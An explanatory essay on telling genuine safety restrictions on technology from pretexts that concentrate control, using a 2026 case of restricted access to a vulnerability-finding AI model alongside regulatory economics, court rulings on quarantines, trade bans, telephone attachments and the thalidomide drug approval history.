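# When safety justifies withholding a technology, and when it concentrates control

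## What is withheld in the name of safety, and how can that concentrate control?

Governments, professional bodies and companies sometimes limit who may have, use or learn about a technology, arguing that open access would cause harm. This argument is the safety rationale, and any such limit is a form of withholding, from a total ban to a licence that most applicants obtain. Withholding is common with dual-use technologies, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, the same knowledge of a virus can help one laboratory make a vaccine and another make a weapon. A single restriction can easily protect the public and also produce concentrated control, in which a few parties decide who may use a technology and others cannot check or replace them.

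In April 2026, the American AI company Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that finds and exploits flaws in software. It gave the model to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, and it did not plan a general release. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company explained that such capabilities would soon spread to people who might misuse them, and that defenders had to start work before then. A defender-first window is a period in which selected defenders have a capability before everyone else.

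Some people without access accepted the reasoning. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". There is also some evidence that defenders used the time well. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared firms that had the model with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they took no longer than before to fix reported ones. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, because the firms disclosed more flaws while the number exploited stayed the same. The extra disclosures therefore did not help attackers, but attacks did not become rarer either. More importantly, the study compared firms with and without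 the model, and nobody has observed what happens when everyone has it, so the findings are good support for giving defenders the model but much weaker support for keeping it from everyone else.

The same facts can also be read less favourably. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, reported that some analysts dismissed limited releases of this sort as marketing, and that some security experts and open-source developers wanted every defender to have the model. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, was struck by "how reliant we are on the judgment of a handful of private actors". In June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations to the first 50 or so, and acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced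 tools.

### Ways of withholding, and who withholds

A ban forbids a use to everyone. A licence permits it to people who qualify and makes it an offence for everyone else, as with practising medicine in most countries. Secrecy withholds knowledge, and a leak can do serious harm. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts widely attribute to the US National Security Agency, and Nolan recounts that the WannaCry attack later used some of the leaked code. An export control keeps a technology, or information about it, from foreigners while still allowing people at home to have it.

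Staged release means releasing a technology in steps, to more users or with more capability over time. Gated access means that only approved parties can use it, usually through a service that its owner controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for sorting AI systems by danger, describes the usual controls, which are a hosted interface or an access agreement, with proof of identity, usage logs and the power to revoke access. With open weights, by contrast, anyone can download an AI model's trained parameters and run it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that a developer who has published the weights can neither take the model back nor monitor what people do with it. Because an owner can still release a closed model later, this is a fair argument for starting closed when the danger is unclear, although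 it also leaves the owner to decide when to open access.

States, professions and firms all withhold technologies, but their reach differs. A state can bind everyone in its territory, including the rivals of whoever benefits. A profession works through training, shared norms and, where the state backs it, licences. A firm can withhold only what it has, so Anthropic's decision did not prevent other companies from building an equivalent model, and Anthropic expected many to do so within 6 to 12 months. A substitute is another route to an equivalent capability, such as a rival's product, theft or independent development. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do by other available means. Nolan describes research by the security firm AISLE which suggests that freely downloadable models could have caught several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. This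 is limited evidence of a smaller marginal risk, because the researchers had first picked out the code that contained the flaws, and locating that code in a large program is much of the work.

A firm's control will probably fade as substitutes arrive, unless a state turns the firm's practice into a rule for all. Leicht, in *Cut Off*, thinks the US government has begun to consider doing this. The government has shown that it can override a firm's list of who gets access. In June 2026 the White House put Mythos and its more heavily safeguarded public version, Fable 5, under export controls covering all foreign nationals. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access, but Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that some early testers kept their preview.

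### What becomes concentrated

The most familiar form of control is market power, the ability to keep rivals out or prices up. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, an open letter of June 2026, accepts that Fable 5 should refuse to help with hacking or bioweapons, but objects that Anthropic also restricted developers from using the model to build competing language models. Anthropic introduced the two limits together, but the danger that plainly justifies the first does little to justify the second. Still, losing access does not always drive people out of business. Independent researchers who sell the flaws they find to software companies had no access to Mythos. Mosk found that those who had specialised in the code of firms with access reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, but they moved to other companies' code and stayed in business.

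Political and military power can shift without any change in prices. Leicht observes that an intelligence agency with a store of undisclosed software flaws would like to know which of them a new model can find, so that it can use them before the owners install a fix. Mosk compares Anthropic's private restriction to an export control, because it distributes a strategic technology along geopolitical lines. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that other countries now know the United States could cut them off from American models at will. It also concedes that temporary restriction may have been right for a first model of this kind.

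The knowledge needed to judge the danger can also be withheld. This is arguably the worst thing to concentrate, since without it outsiders can't tell whether the other concentrations are worth accepting. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI sought significant control in October 2026 over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic answered that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports and said that it redacts confidential information. Even if both companies behave well, the details that a laboratory regards as its property may be the ones an outsider needs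 to assess the risk.

Withholding does not always create this last problem to the same degree. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it published cryptographic hashes of many unpatched flaws. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that reveals nothing about the contents but lets anyone confirm, once the text is public, that the author had it when the hash was published. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also ran its own tests of the model. Mosk notes that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. Outsiders could therefore check part of the safety rationale without having the model.

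### Why motives settle so little

People who distrust a restriction usually ask who profits from it. George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that as a rule an industry acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He reasoned that firms may want to use the state's power to coerce to obtain cash subsidies, barriers to new rivals, curbs on substitute products or help in fixing prices. Barriers are usually worth more to them than cash, because every newcomer to the industry would claim a share of the cash. Voters put up with the rule because it costs each of them less than the trouble of finding out about it, whereas the industry has enough at stake to pay for campaigns and organise votes. Economists now use the term "regulatory capture" for the steering of public rules toward the interests of the industry they govern.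 Stigler never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese remark in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

Stigler's best evidence here concerns trucks. By the early 1930s every American state limited their weight, and there was a legitimate public reason to do so, since heavy trucks damage roads. Stigler found that limits on four-wheel trucks were looser in states with better roads, as that reason would predict. But they were also looser where more farms had trucks, and where the average rail haul was longer, so that railways had less to fear from the competition. Both public protection and private interest shaped the rules. (For six-wheel trucks, his estimate of the effect of road quality is too imprecise to show much.) Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway,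 but 14,000 pounds on trucks that served only one. Road damage cannot explain that difference, because the same load does the same damage whichever stations a truck serves. A stated safety reason that does not explain the restriction actually adopted is a pretext, and we can see that from the rule alone, without knowing the lawmakers' intentions.

Stigler's general claim is less well supported than his examples. When he tried to predict which states would license eleven occupations early, more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he admitted that the results were not robust. A reassessment in ProMarket fifty years later uses his most famous sentence as its main example of overclaiming. The economist Sam Peltzman has since offered a milder version of the claim, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises: rules that improve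 health or safety on balance can still favour big, established firms. Requiring proof that new drugs are safe and effective, for example, imposes an expense that a large company can bear far more easily than a small one.

Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), explained how such rules find support. He had joined the US government in 1976 expecting to teach regulators economics, and was surprised to meet industry representatives who feared he might abolish costly rules. His model is the law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support it because they think drinking is wrong, which supplies the public reason for the law, while bootleggers support it because it shuts their legal competitors for a day. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called the theory "perhaps novel but crude", and it leaves out the important possibility that one party may play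 both roles. R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private governance of AI to public regulation, acknowledges that members of an industry may sincerely share the advocates' worries.

A bootlegger's support for a law shows only that he expects to gain by it. He would back it whether it halved Sunday drinking or made no difference, so his support is not evidence of either. The Baptist's sincerity is not much better as evidence, because sincere people are often wrong about what a law will do. Motive may be a good reason to look harder at a restriction. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, for instance, argues that established companies would gain from a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow AI development. Even if they would, that does not settle how much harm the slowdown would prevent.

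### Counting the holder's gain

Suppose rule A restricts a technology to one approved holder. The rule prevents harm worth 100, but the excluded users lose 30. With no competitors, the holder charges its remaining customers 40 more in total than before. The table compares rule A with three other rules, which differ in whether they prevent the harm and whether they give the holder control. "The public" means everyone except the holder.

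| | Concentrates control | Does not concentrate control |
|---|---|---|
| Reduces harm | Rule A: 100 − 30 − 40. The public gains 30, the holder gains 40. | Rule B: 100 − 30. The public gains 70. |
| Does not reduce harm | Rule C: 0 − 30 − 40. The public loses 70, the holder gains 40. | Rule D: 0 − 30. The public loses 30. |

The holder gains 40 under both rule A and rule C, but the public is 100 better off under A. Looking only at who profits would miss this difference, so the holder's gain does not show that rule A is unjustified. If the only alternative is no rule, the public should accept rule A and tolerate the profit.

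Rule B is still better, even though society as a whole comes out at 70 under either rule because rule A merely moves 40 from customers to the holder. That transfer leaves the public 40 worse off and gives the holder a reason worth 40 to defend the rule whatever happens to the hazard. If people repair the weak points, or substitutes make the restriction pointless, the harm prevented might fall from 100 to 50. Rule B would then still leave the public 20 ahead, while rule A would leave it 20 behind and the holder would gain as much as ever. The public benefits from rule A only while the harm prevented exceeds 70, and from rule B while it exceeds 30. Any money the holder spends on lobbying to keep rule A also reduces the total. These figures leave out political power and control of knowledge, which may be the larger harm and which nobody knows how to price.

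Rule B isn't always available. The holder may be willing to develop the technology or screen its users only for the prospect of the 40, in which case removing the gain also removes the protection. But often a rule can keep the restriction and drop the reward. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which its defenders justified by the need for domestic supplies in wartime, and which cost the country $5 billion or more a year. He pointed out that a tariff could also have kept out foreign oil, and the treasury would have kept the profits that the quota gave to refiners. Similarly, a regulator can auction a fixed number of licences, or grant one to every applicant who meets a published standard. Anthropic has suggested that an independent third-party body might be the ideal home for programmes like Glasswing in the medium term. Whether that would turn rule A into rule B depends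 on who would control the body and whether it could admit a defender whom Anthropic would rather exclude.

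## How do ethicists, courts and trade bodies tell protection from pretext?

In the example of rules A to D, we knew how much harm each rule would prevent. With a real restriction, people have to argue about how much it would prevent, and whoever imposes it usually knows the most about the danger. Ethicists and lawyers have worked out criteria for such arguments, mostly for graver matters than access to a product, such as confining the sick or suspending civil rights. The criteria apply fairly well to products too, because in each case someone limits what others may do, gives safety as the reason and asks them to believe it.

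### Two published lists

Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, proposed five conditions that a public-health measure should meet before it overrides liberty, privacy or another moral claim. The measure should be likely to achieve its goal (effectiveness), and its benefits should outweigh the moral claims it infringes (proportionality). Officials should prefer a less troubling strategy that would achieve the same goal (necessity), and should infringe as little as the goal allows (least infringement). They should also explain and justify the measure to the people it affects (public justification).

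Tuberculosis is their example of necessity. Other things being equal, giving patients an incentive to finish their treatment is better than detaining them until they do, so whoever wants detention bears the burden of proof. Advocates of detention need a good-faith belief, supported by reasons, that it is necessary, but in many contexts they don't have to try incentives first and show that they failed. *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics* (2017) raises the reasonable objection that these two conditions, out of the five, are logically equivalent, because a harsher version of a measure was never necessary if a milder one would have worked.

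The longest example in the article is screening for HIV. Before doctors had an effective treatment, some people called for compulsory testing of pregnant women, and Childress and colleagues think this proposal failed all five conditions. After researchers established that the drug zidovudine could interrupt transmission from mother to child, the case for some kind of screening became much stronger, and the dispute moved on to whether it should be compulsory. So a measure that fails the conditions can come much closer to meeting them a few years later, and presumably the reverse can happen too. This is a good reason to review any restriction after a while, although review is not one of the five conditions.

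Human-rights lawyers had already written a stricter list. The United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation of Provisions* (1984) interpret the clauses of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights that let states limit the Covenant's rights. Professors, practitioners and other experts adopted the text at a conference in Siracusa, Italy, according to the International Commission of Jurists' edition, *The Siracusa principles on the limitation and derogation provisions* (1984). The text is therefore expert opinion and does not itself bind any state.

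Under the Siracusa Principles, a limit on rights must respond to a pressing need, be proportionate and non-discriminatory, and use no more restrictive means than its purpose requires. The state must justify the limit, and people must be able to challenge its abuse and obtain a remedy. The Principles also forbid a state to use national security "as a pretext for imposing vague or arbitrary limitations". A government may suspend rights in an emergency only if an actual or imminent danger threatens the life of the nation. It must end the suspension as soon as it can and submit to prompt and periodic review by the legislature.

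Both lists are meant for governments. Childress and colleagues point out that private groups often have more freedom because they don't have to justify their actions to the political public as a whole. These groups still have moral duties, including openness about conflicts of interest. A company that profits from withholding a technology for safety reasons has such a conflict.

### A quarantine and a salmon ban

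On 28 May 1900, in *Wong Wai v. Williamson*, a federal judge barred San Francisco's board of health from inoculating Chinese residents against their will or confining them to the city (Morrow, 1900). The board attributed nine deaths in Chinatown to bubonic plague, and the same day it asked the city for power to quarantine the district. On 29 May it closed off twelve blocks where more than 10,000 people lived. Jew Ho, a grocer whose customers from outside could no longer reach his shop, sued on behalf of the Chinese residents and won on 15 June.

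In *Jew Ho v. Williamson et al*, Morrow (1900) left the question of whether there was plague to the board, although he did not believe there was any. A number of reputable physicians had sworn that there was none, nobody had produced a living patient, and Morrow wrote that he found this evidence sufficient. But the board had reputable physicians of its own, and he added that even a suspicion of plague would oblige it to act.

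Morrow then asked whether the measure suited the danger. A normal quarantine isolates the infected house to limit the spread of disease. The board had instead confined a whole district and let its inhabitants mix freely, including those of two or three blocks where no case had appeared. Morrow reasoned that if the plague was there, this was a way to spread it. The order was written to cover everyone within certain streets, but in practice the line ran behind some of the houses. On one block of Stockton Street it left out two places that belonged to people of another race, while their Chinese neighbours had to stay inside it. The board explained that the Chinese might infect each other. Morrow rejected this as discrimination and, quoting an earlier ruling on Chinese laundries, called it a law administered "with an evil eye and an unequal hand".

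He still let the board quarantine any place it had reason to think infected. Residents' own doctors could go on treating suspected patients, and a physician chosen by a Chinese association could attend the autopsies. This let the people under restriction check the evidence against them, which the board had largely kept to itself until then.

Morrow was wrong about the plague, which was in San Francisco and had killed more than a hundred people there by 1904. His ruling was still sound. We now know that rat fleas spread bubonic plague far more than patients do, and a police line does not stop rats, so the quarantine was even less suitable than he thought. He needed no medical knowledge to make his point about Stockton Street. A judge who can't assess a hazard, or assesses it badly, may still see that a restriction doesn't fit it.

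Comparing like cases is a fairly powerful check on pretext. In discussing measures that protect people from themselves, Childress and colleagues suggest that demanding consistency may guard against rationalisation and bad faith, particularly where motives are mixed. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has turned the idea into law. Its agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health lets each member choose its own level of protection, even zero risk, but forbids arbitrarily different levels in comparable situations if the result is discrimination or a "disguised restriction" on trade.

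Australia banned imports of uncooked salmon in 1975 to keep out fish diseases, and Canada later challenged the ban. In *Australia–Salmon* (1998), the WTO's Appellate Body compared the salmon with bait herring and live ornamental fish, which Australia let in although they posed at least as great a risk of bringing in disease. The judges treated this large, unexplained difference as a warning sign. Another was that Australia's risk assessment had found that disease might enter with the salmon, but hadn't properly estimated how likely that was. They also considered that a 1995 draft report had recommended admitting salmon under certain conditions, while the final 1996 report recommended keeping the ban, and that Australia had no comparably strict controls on moving salmon within its own borders.

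None of these facts alone proves protectionism. A department may change its mind between a draft and a final report because it has learnt something. Together, though, they persuaded the Appellate Body that the ban was a disguised restriction on trade, and it did not need to establish what any official had intended. It could not decide whether a milder measure would have been enough, because the lower panel had examined the wrong rule and had not established the necessary facts. The comparison between salmon and herring also does not by itself show which rule is mistaken, since a country that treats salmon more strictly can become consistent by restricting herring.

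### When the safety claim comes from a competitor

San Francisco's board of health did not compete with the grocers affected by its restrictions, but in other cases the people who impose a restriction compete with those it excludes, or make money from the customers the restriction ties to them.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a rule that the society had added to its code of ethics in 1964. The rule barred engineers from giving a client a price, or any figure that would allow a comparison of prices, until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that the rule protected the public because engineers who had to underbid each other would make deceptively low offers and then do inferior work, endangering the people who used their buildings and bridges.

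The trial court made no finding on whether competition had led to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court held that it did not need one. Congress had chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act, the main American law against restraints of trade, so an industry that considers itself too dangerous for competition must ask Congress for an exemption. Badly made cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can also kill people. If danger were an excuse, the Court reasoned, little of the Act would remain, and judges would be trying to protect the public "by conferring monopoly privileges on the manufacturers". NSPE, the society in the case, notes that the Court applied the same principle in 2021 to limits on education-related compensation for college athletes.

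This ruling is about who may decide, so it doesn't prove that the engineers invented the danger. But some details make their claim hard to believe. The ban covered simple and complicated projects alike, and experienced clients as well as novices. Until 1968 the society also let members bid on price for work abroad wherever local law or practice required it, although a badly designed bridge is just as dangerous there. There was also an obvious milder alternative, which was to let clients who worried about quality choose an engineer on reputation and ignore price. Congress had told federal agencies to buy engineering services in much this way. The position changes when a legislature grants the privilege, as Louisiana did with slaughtering in New Orleans, or when a profession runs a state licensing board, as dentists did in North Carolina.

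In *Hilti AG v Commission of the European Communities* (1991), the European Court of First Instance considered a safety defence from a single powerful firm. Hilti made nail guns, which use an exploding cartridge to drive a nail into concrete or steel, and held between 70% and 80% of the relevant market for nails. It supplied the cartridge strips for its guns only to people who also bought its nails, and two British makers of compatible nails complained. Hilti answered that their nails were defective, that it had a duty of care to users, and that tying the two products together kept dangerous nails out of its tools. It submitted technical reports on corrosion and brittleness in support.

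The judges focused on Hilti's failure to ask the British authorities for a ruling, although Britain had laws against dangerous products and misleading advertisements and authorities to enforce them. Hilti argued that going to the authorities would have hurt its rivals more than its own conduct did. The court rejected this argument. If the authorities had agreed with Hilti, they could have banned the nails without violating anyone's legitimate rights, and if they had disagreed, Hilti would have found it very hard to maintain its claims. The court concluded that a dominant firm has no business driving out products that it "rightly or wrongly" regards as dangerous.

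The European Commission, which had fined Hilti 6 million ECU (the forerunner of the euro), pointed to further signs that safety was not the firm's main concern. Hilti had told its salesmen not to put criticisms of the rival nails in writing. It had neither contacted the other manufacturers about the supposed danger nor taken basic steps to warn its own users. If a firm believes a product may injure people, we expect it to warn them, because a warning costs little and can protect even those who have already bought the product. I would not treat such silence as conclusive in general, since a firm may fear a lawsuit, as Hilti said it did. But if a firm avoids every independent check on its claim, others have little reason to accept it.

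Neither court established whether the product or practice was dangerous. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, came closer in *Nixing the Fix* (2021), a report to Congress on how manufacturers stop owners and independent shops from repairing products. Manufacturers had argued, among other things, that careless repairs could set lithium-ion batteries on fire. They can, but the restriction only helps if authorised repairers cause fewer fires than the people it excludes. The FTC found that manufacturers had not backed up their claims that authorised repairers took more care or that independent shops neglected precautions, and concluded overall that there was "scant evidence" for manufacturers' justifications. That lack of evidence matters a good deal when manufacturers are asking for the restriction and hold most of the repair records, though it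 does not show that independent repair is equally safe.

### The six tests

Six tests for a restriction on a technology follow from this material. "The holder" means whoever has the technology or controls access to it.

| Test | Question | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Shown hazard | Has anyone shown how open access would cause harm, and roughly how likely that is? | *Australia–Salmon*; Siracusa Principles |
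| Real reduction of it | Would the restriction, as its authors actually drew it, make the harm rarer or smaller? | Childress and colleagues; Morrow; the FTC |
| No milder measure that would do | Could a warning, a standard or a narrower limit achieve about as much? | Childress and colleagues; Siracusa Principles |
| Equal rules for holder and rivals | Does the holder meet the standard it sets for others, and do similar risks receive similar treatment? | Morrow; *Australia–Salmon* |
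| Public reasons with a right of challenge | Can excluded people learn the reasons and contest them before someone independent? | Childress and colleagues; Siracusa Principles; Court of First Instance |
| End date or review | Does the restriction lapse, or must someone justify it again? | Siracusa Principles |

This list leaves out proportionality, or whether the protection outweighs the harm, which is on both published lists. The six tests have a different purpose, which is to help us find out whether a restriction protects anybody and how much control it gives the holder. We still need to judge proportionality separately, as with rules A to D, because a restriction could pass all six tests and do more harm than good. For instance, it might prevent a few minor injuries by keeping a valuable medicine from millions of people.

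A failed test is also not always a sign of pretext, because honest officials misjudge hazards and forget to set review dates. Failing the test of real reduction or equal rules is stronger evidence, because the stated reason then does not explain the restriction. The double load for Texan trucks that served only one railway station and the line behind the houses on Stockton Street both failed in this way. A missing end date is weaker evidence about motives, although it can do as much damage over time, as rule A would once the hazard had shrunk.

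The sources disagree about how strong the evidence of a hazard must be. Morrow thought that a health board should act on a suspicion, whereas under the Siracusa Principles a state may not take emergency measures "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". Part of the disagreement comes from the stakes, because suspending a nation's civil rights is far worse than isolating a house. WTO law has a sensible compromise when the science is incomplete. A government may act provisionally on the information it has, but it must look for better information and review the measure within a reasonable time. On this approach, weak evidence can justify a temporary restriction, and the weaker the evidence, the sooner the review should come. It would be unreasonable to require past accidents before anyone may restrict a technology whose first accident could be a disaster.

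### From a veto to a standard: attachments to the telephone

AT&T ran most of the American telephone network in the mid-twentieth century, and its subsidiary Western Electric made the telephones. AT&T's tariff, the terms of service it filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), barred customers from attaching any device the company had not supplied. The safety rationale was that an outside device might damage the network or spoil the service for others. AT&T also made money by supplying the equipment.

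The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep other people in the room from overhearing a call. Its maker complained to the FCC in 1948. In 1955 the FCC sided with AT&T, reasoning that the cup impaired the service by distorting the speaker's voice. A federal appeals court reversed the decision in *Hush-A-Phone v. United States* (1956). Callers could get the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which nobody proposed to forbid. The court held that subscribers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". Under the six tests, AT&T had not shown a hazard to anyone except the two people on the call, who could stop using the cup.

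AT&T responded by loosening the tariff as little as it could. The next important device, the Carterfone, linked a two-way radio to the telephone network, so someone in a vehicle or on an oil field could speak to a person at home. The user laid an ordinary handset in a cradle, with no direct electrical connection. In its *Carterfone* decision (1968), the FCC found that the device met a need and did not harm the telephone system. It struck down the general ban, which had covered harmless and harmful devices alike while AT&T's own equipment could connect freely. The ban failed the test of equal rules, and a ban on harmful devices alone would have been a milder measure. The FCC added that telephone companies could still keep out devices that did cause harm, and could propose reasonable standards for doing so.

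Some devices could harm the telephone network or the people who worked on it. A badly made device with a direct electrical connection might send a dangerous voltage down the line to a repair worker, or a signal strong enough to disturb other people's calls. AT&T now allowed such connections, but customers who used another company's equipment had to connect it through a protective unit that the telephone company supplied and charged for. The telephone company's own equipment needed no such unit. In 1970 the National Academy of Sciences, which the FCC had asked for advice, confirmed that uncontrolled connection could cause harm. It found two acceptable ways to prevent this, either a protective unit or technical standards with a programme to certify equipment that met them. AT&T's rule therefore addressed a demonstrated hazard, but it exempted the telephone company's own equipment, and certification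 was a milder alternative.

The FCC adopted that measure in 1975, and the rules took effect in 1977 after litigation. They defined harm as electrical hazards to telephone workers, damage to the companies' equipment, malfunction of billing equipment, and worse service for other people. A manufacturer tested its product against published limits and registered it with the FCC, and the customer could then plug it into a standard socket. The telephone companies' own equipment had to meet the same limits. A company could disconnect a device that caused harm, but it had to tell the customer, who could correct the fault or complain to the FCC.

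AT&T's network stayed protected, but AT&T no longer decided who could connect to it. This is the step from rule A to rule B in the earlier example, where the restriction remains but no longer rewards its holder. It worked because engineers could list and measure the ways a telephone might harm the network, and because publishing the limits did not help anyone do damage. No one can write such a standard until someone can say what makes a product dangerous. If the danger comes from people who mean to cause harm, they may learn what to try from a detailed standard. An independent body can still decide who gets access in these cases, but it will need more discretion than the FCC did, so its decisions will be harder for outsiders to check.

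### Why many restrictions escape these tests

Courts are slow. Registration began 29 years after the complaint about the Hush-A-Phone. The engineers' rule was fourteen years old when the Supreme Court condemned it, and Australia's salmon ban was more than twenty years old when it was condemned. The European Commission received the first complaint about Hilti in 1982, and the firm's appeal was still undecided in November 1993, when Jacobs (1993) advised the judges in *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Jacobs*. Hilti had, however, provisionally given up the disputed practices in 1985. Jew Ho, who was living behind a police line, got his ruling within three weeks. Where a technology changes every few months, a judgment that takes nine years will mostly come too late to be of practical use. The government may also rewrite a rule before the courts have finished reviewing it, as it did during the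 mathematician Daniel Bernstein's suit over encryption.

A court victory does not always end a restriction. On 16 June 1900, the day after the ruling for Jew Ho, Chinese residents tried to leave San Francisco by steamer for other places in California. *Wong Wai v. Williamson (1900)* records that they could not get passage without a certificate from the federal quarantine officer, one of the people bound by the injunction of 28 May.

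Many restrictions never reach a court because no law requires the holder to justify them. The U.S. Supreme Court objected to an agreement among engineers not to discuss prices, but accepted that any one of them could decline to do so. Hilti had to justify its conduct because it dominated a market. A company that develops a new technology and withholds it will often fall outside both rules, at least until it becomes dominant or makes an agreement with competitors. Customers, journalists and legislators can still put the six tests to such a company as questions, but they have no power to make it reply.

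Judges also tend to defer when the possible harm is very large. Morrow promised health officials "the widest discretion" in the presence of a great calamity, and there is a sound argument for this. If a judge wrongly lifts a restriction on a deadly disease, many people may die, whereas wrongly keeping it usually does less harm and leaves time to correct the error. But such deference also makes a pretext more useful, since anyone can get more of it by describing a bigger catastrophe. Morrow deferred to the officials on whether the plague existed, but decided for himself whether the quarantine was a suitable response. The Siracusa Principles similarly state that in an emergency the national authorities' own judgment "cannot be accepted as conclusive".

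When the evidence is secret, outsiders can't apply most of the tests, and a court may decline to apply them too. Childress and colleagues allow that officials may in rare cases withhold information temporarily, for example when it raises serious concerns about national security. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused because the plane had been testing secret equipment, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. When the report became public around half a century later, it described an engine fire and neglected maintenance but did not explain how the secret equipment worked. A federal appeals court declined to reopen the case in 2005, reasoning that even details about the aircraft might have helped an enemy in the early Cold War. That may be right, but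 the trial judge had offered to read the report alone, which would have let someone other than the Air Force decide whether the secrecy was justified.

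## How did safety rules for thalidomide first protect patients and later hinder competitors?

A single dose of thalidomide, a sedative, can kill or deform a fetus. In the United States, a government doctor kept it off the market in 1960. In the 2000s, the company then selling it was slow to supply samples to firms that wanted to make cheaper copies, and one of those firms sued. The hazard was the same both times, so we can compare the two restrictions without arguing about how dangerous the drug is.

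### Kelsey's refusal

The German company Chemie Grünenthal sold thalidomide without a prescription as a sedative with supposedly no side effects, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Its American licensee, Richardson-Merrell, applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in September 1960, as WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) recounts. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had worked there for about a month. Since 1938, the law had required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it, but not that it worked. An application took effect after sixty days unless the agency objected.

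Kelsey objected that Merrell had offered anecdotes from doctors in place of clinical data, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. She had once reviewed papers for the American Medical Association, where she learnt which doctors kept putting their names to weak articles, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. In December 1960 a British doctor reported pain and tingling in the hands and feet of long-term users. Kelsey then asked, among other things, why nobody had studied the drug in pregnancy and what a drug that affected an adult's nerves might do to a fetus, according to WIS Archive's *Between the Children and Catastrophe a Woman*. Each time she found the application incomplete, Merrell had to resubmit it and the sixty-day review period began again. The company telephoned, wrote and visited, hoping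 to launch before Christmas, when sedatives sold best.

Kelsey did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* recounts that a Grünenthal employee's wife who had taken samples of the drug gave birth to a girl without ears on Christmas Day 1956. Doctors did not make the connection until late 1961. Grünenthal then stopped selling the drug in Germany, and Merrell withdrew its American application in March 1962. WETA counts more than 2,500 affected babies in Germany and 17 in the United States. The usual worldwide estimate, repeated by A Mighty Girl, is more than 10,000, though it can only be rough. Kelsey's refusal did not keep the drug from everyone, because some of the American mothers had taken tablets that Merrell gave to more than a thousand doctors for loosely supervised trials, which the law then allowed.

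Kelsey therefore had good evidence of nerve damage but only a suspicion about the danger that mattered most. I think most people would still say she was right, and hindsight is only part of the reason. Patients had other sedatives, so they lost fairly little by waiting, and Merrell was in a better position than anyone to produce the missing data. Her refusal was also provisional, since Merrell could reopen the question whenever it had new data.

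### What the 1962 amendments cost

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices since 1959. He wanted to make companies license their patents to rivals after three years, but Congress dropped that idea. After newspapers told Kelsey's story in July 1962, Congress revived his bill as a safety measure, and it became law in October. The law required companies to prove, with well-controlled studies, that a new drug worked. It also ended automatic approval and tightened the rules for trials.

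Requiring proof of efficacy was an odd response to thalidomide, which was an effective sedative and whose approval Kelsey had blocked using powers dating from 1938. The requirement was useful for other reasons, but it made new drugs slower and more expensive to develop. It therefore raised the cost of competing with drug monopolies, which the bill was originally meant to weaken.

Officials also had little reason to hurry. When a regulator approves a harmful drug, the victims and their families know whom to blame, but people who die while a good drug is delayed usually never learn that it existed. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August 1962, but an official who approved a good drug six months early would be unlikely to receive one. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, complained that he could not find a single congressional inquiry into a failure to approve a drug, while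 inquiries into approvals were too many to count.

Sam Peltzman tried to measure the damage from the 1962 amendments in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used the earlier relationship between market size and the number of new drugs each year to predict how many would have appeared without the amendments. The actual number was less than half the prediction, and he attributed the whole gap to the law. He valued the missing drugs by estimating, from sales and prices, how much more patients would have paid for new drugs than they were charged. He then subtracted the money the law saved people from wasting on useless drugs, which he judged by whether sales of new drugs fell as doctors gained experience with them. He concluded that the amendments cost patients about as much as a 5–10% tax on prescription drugs.

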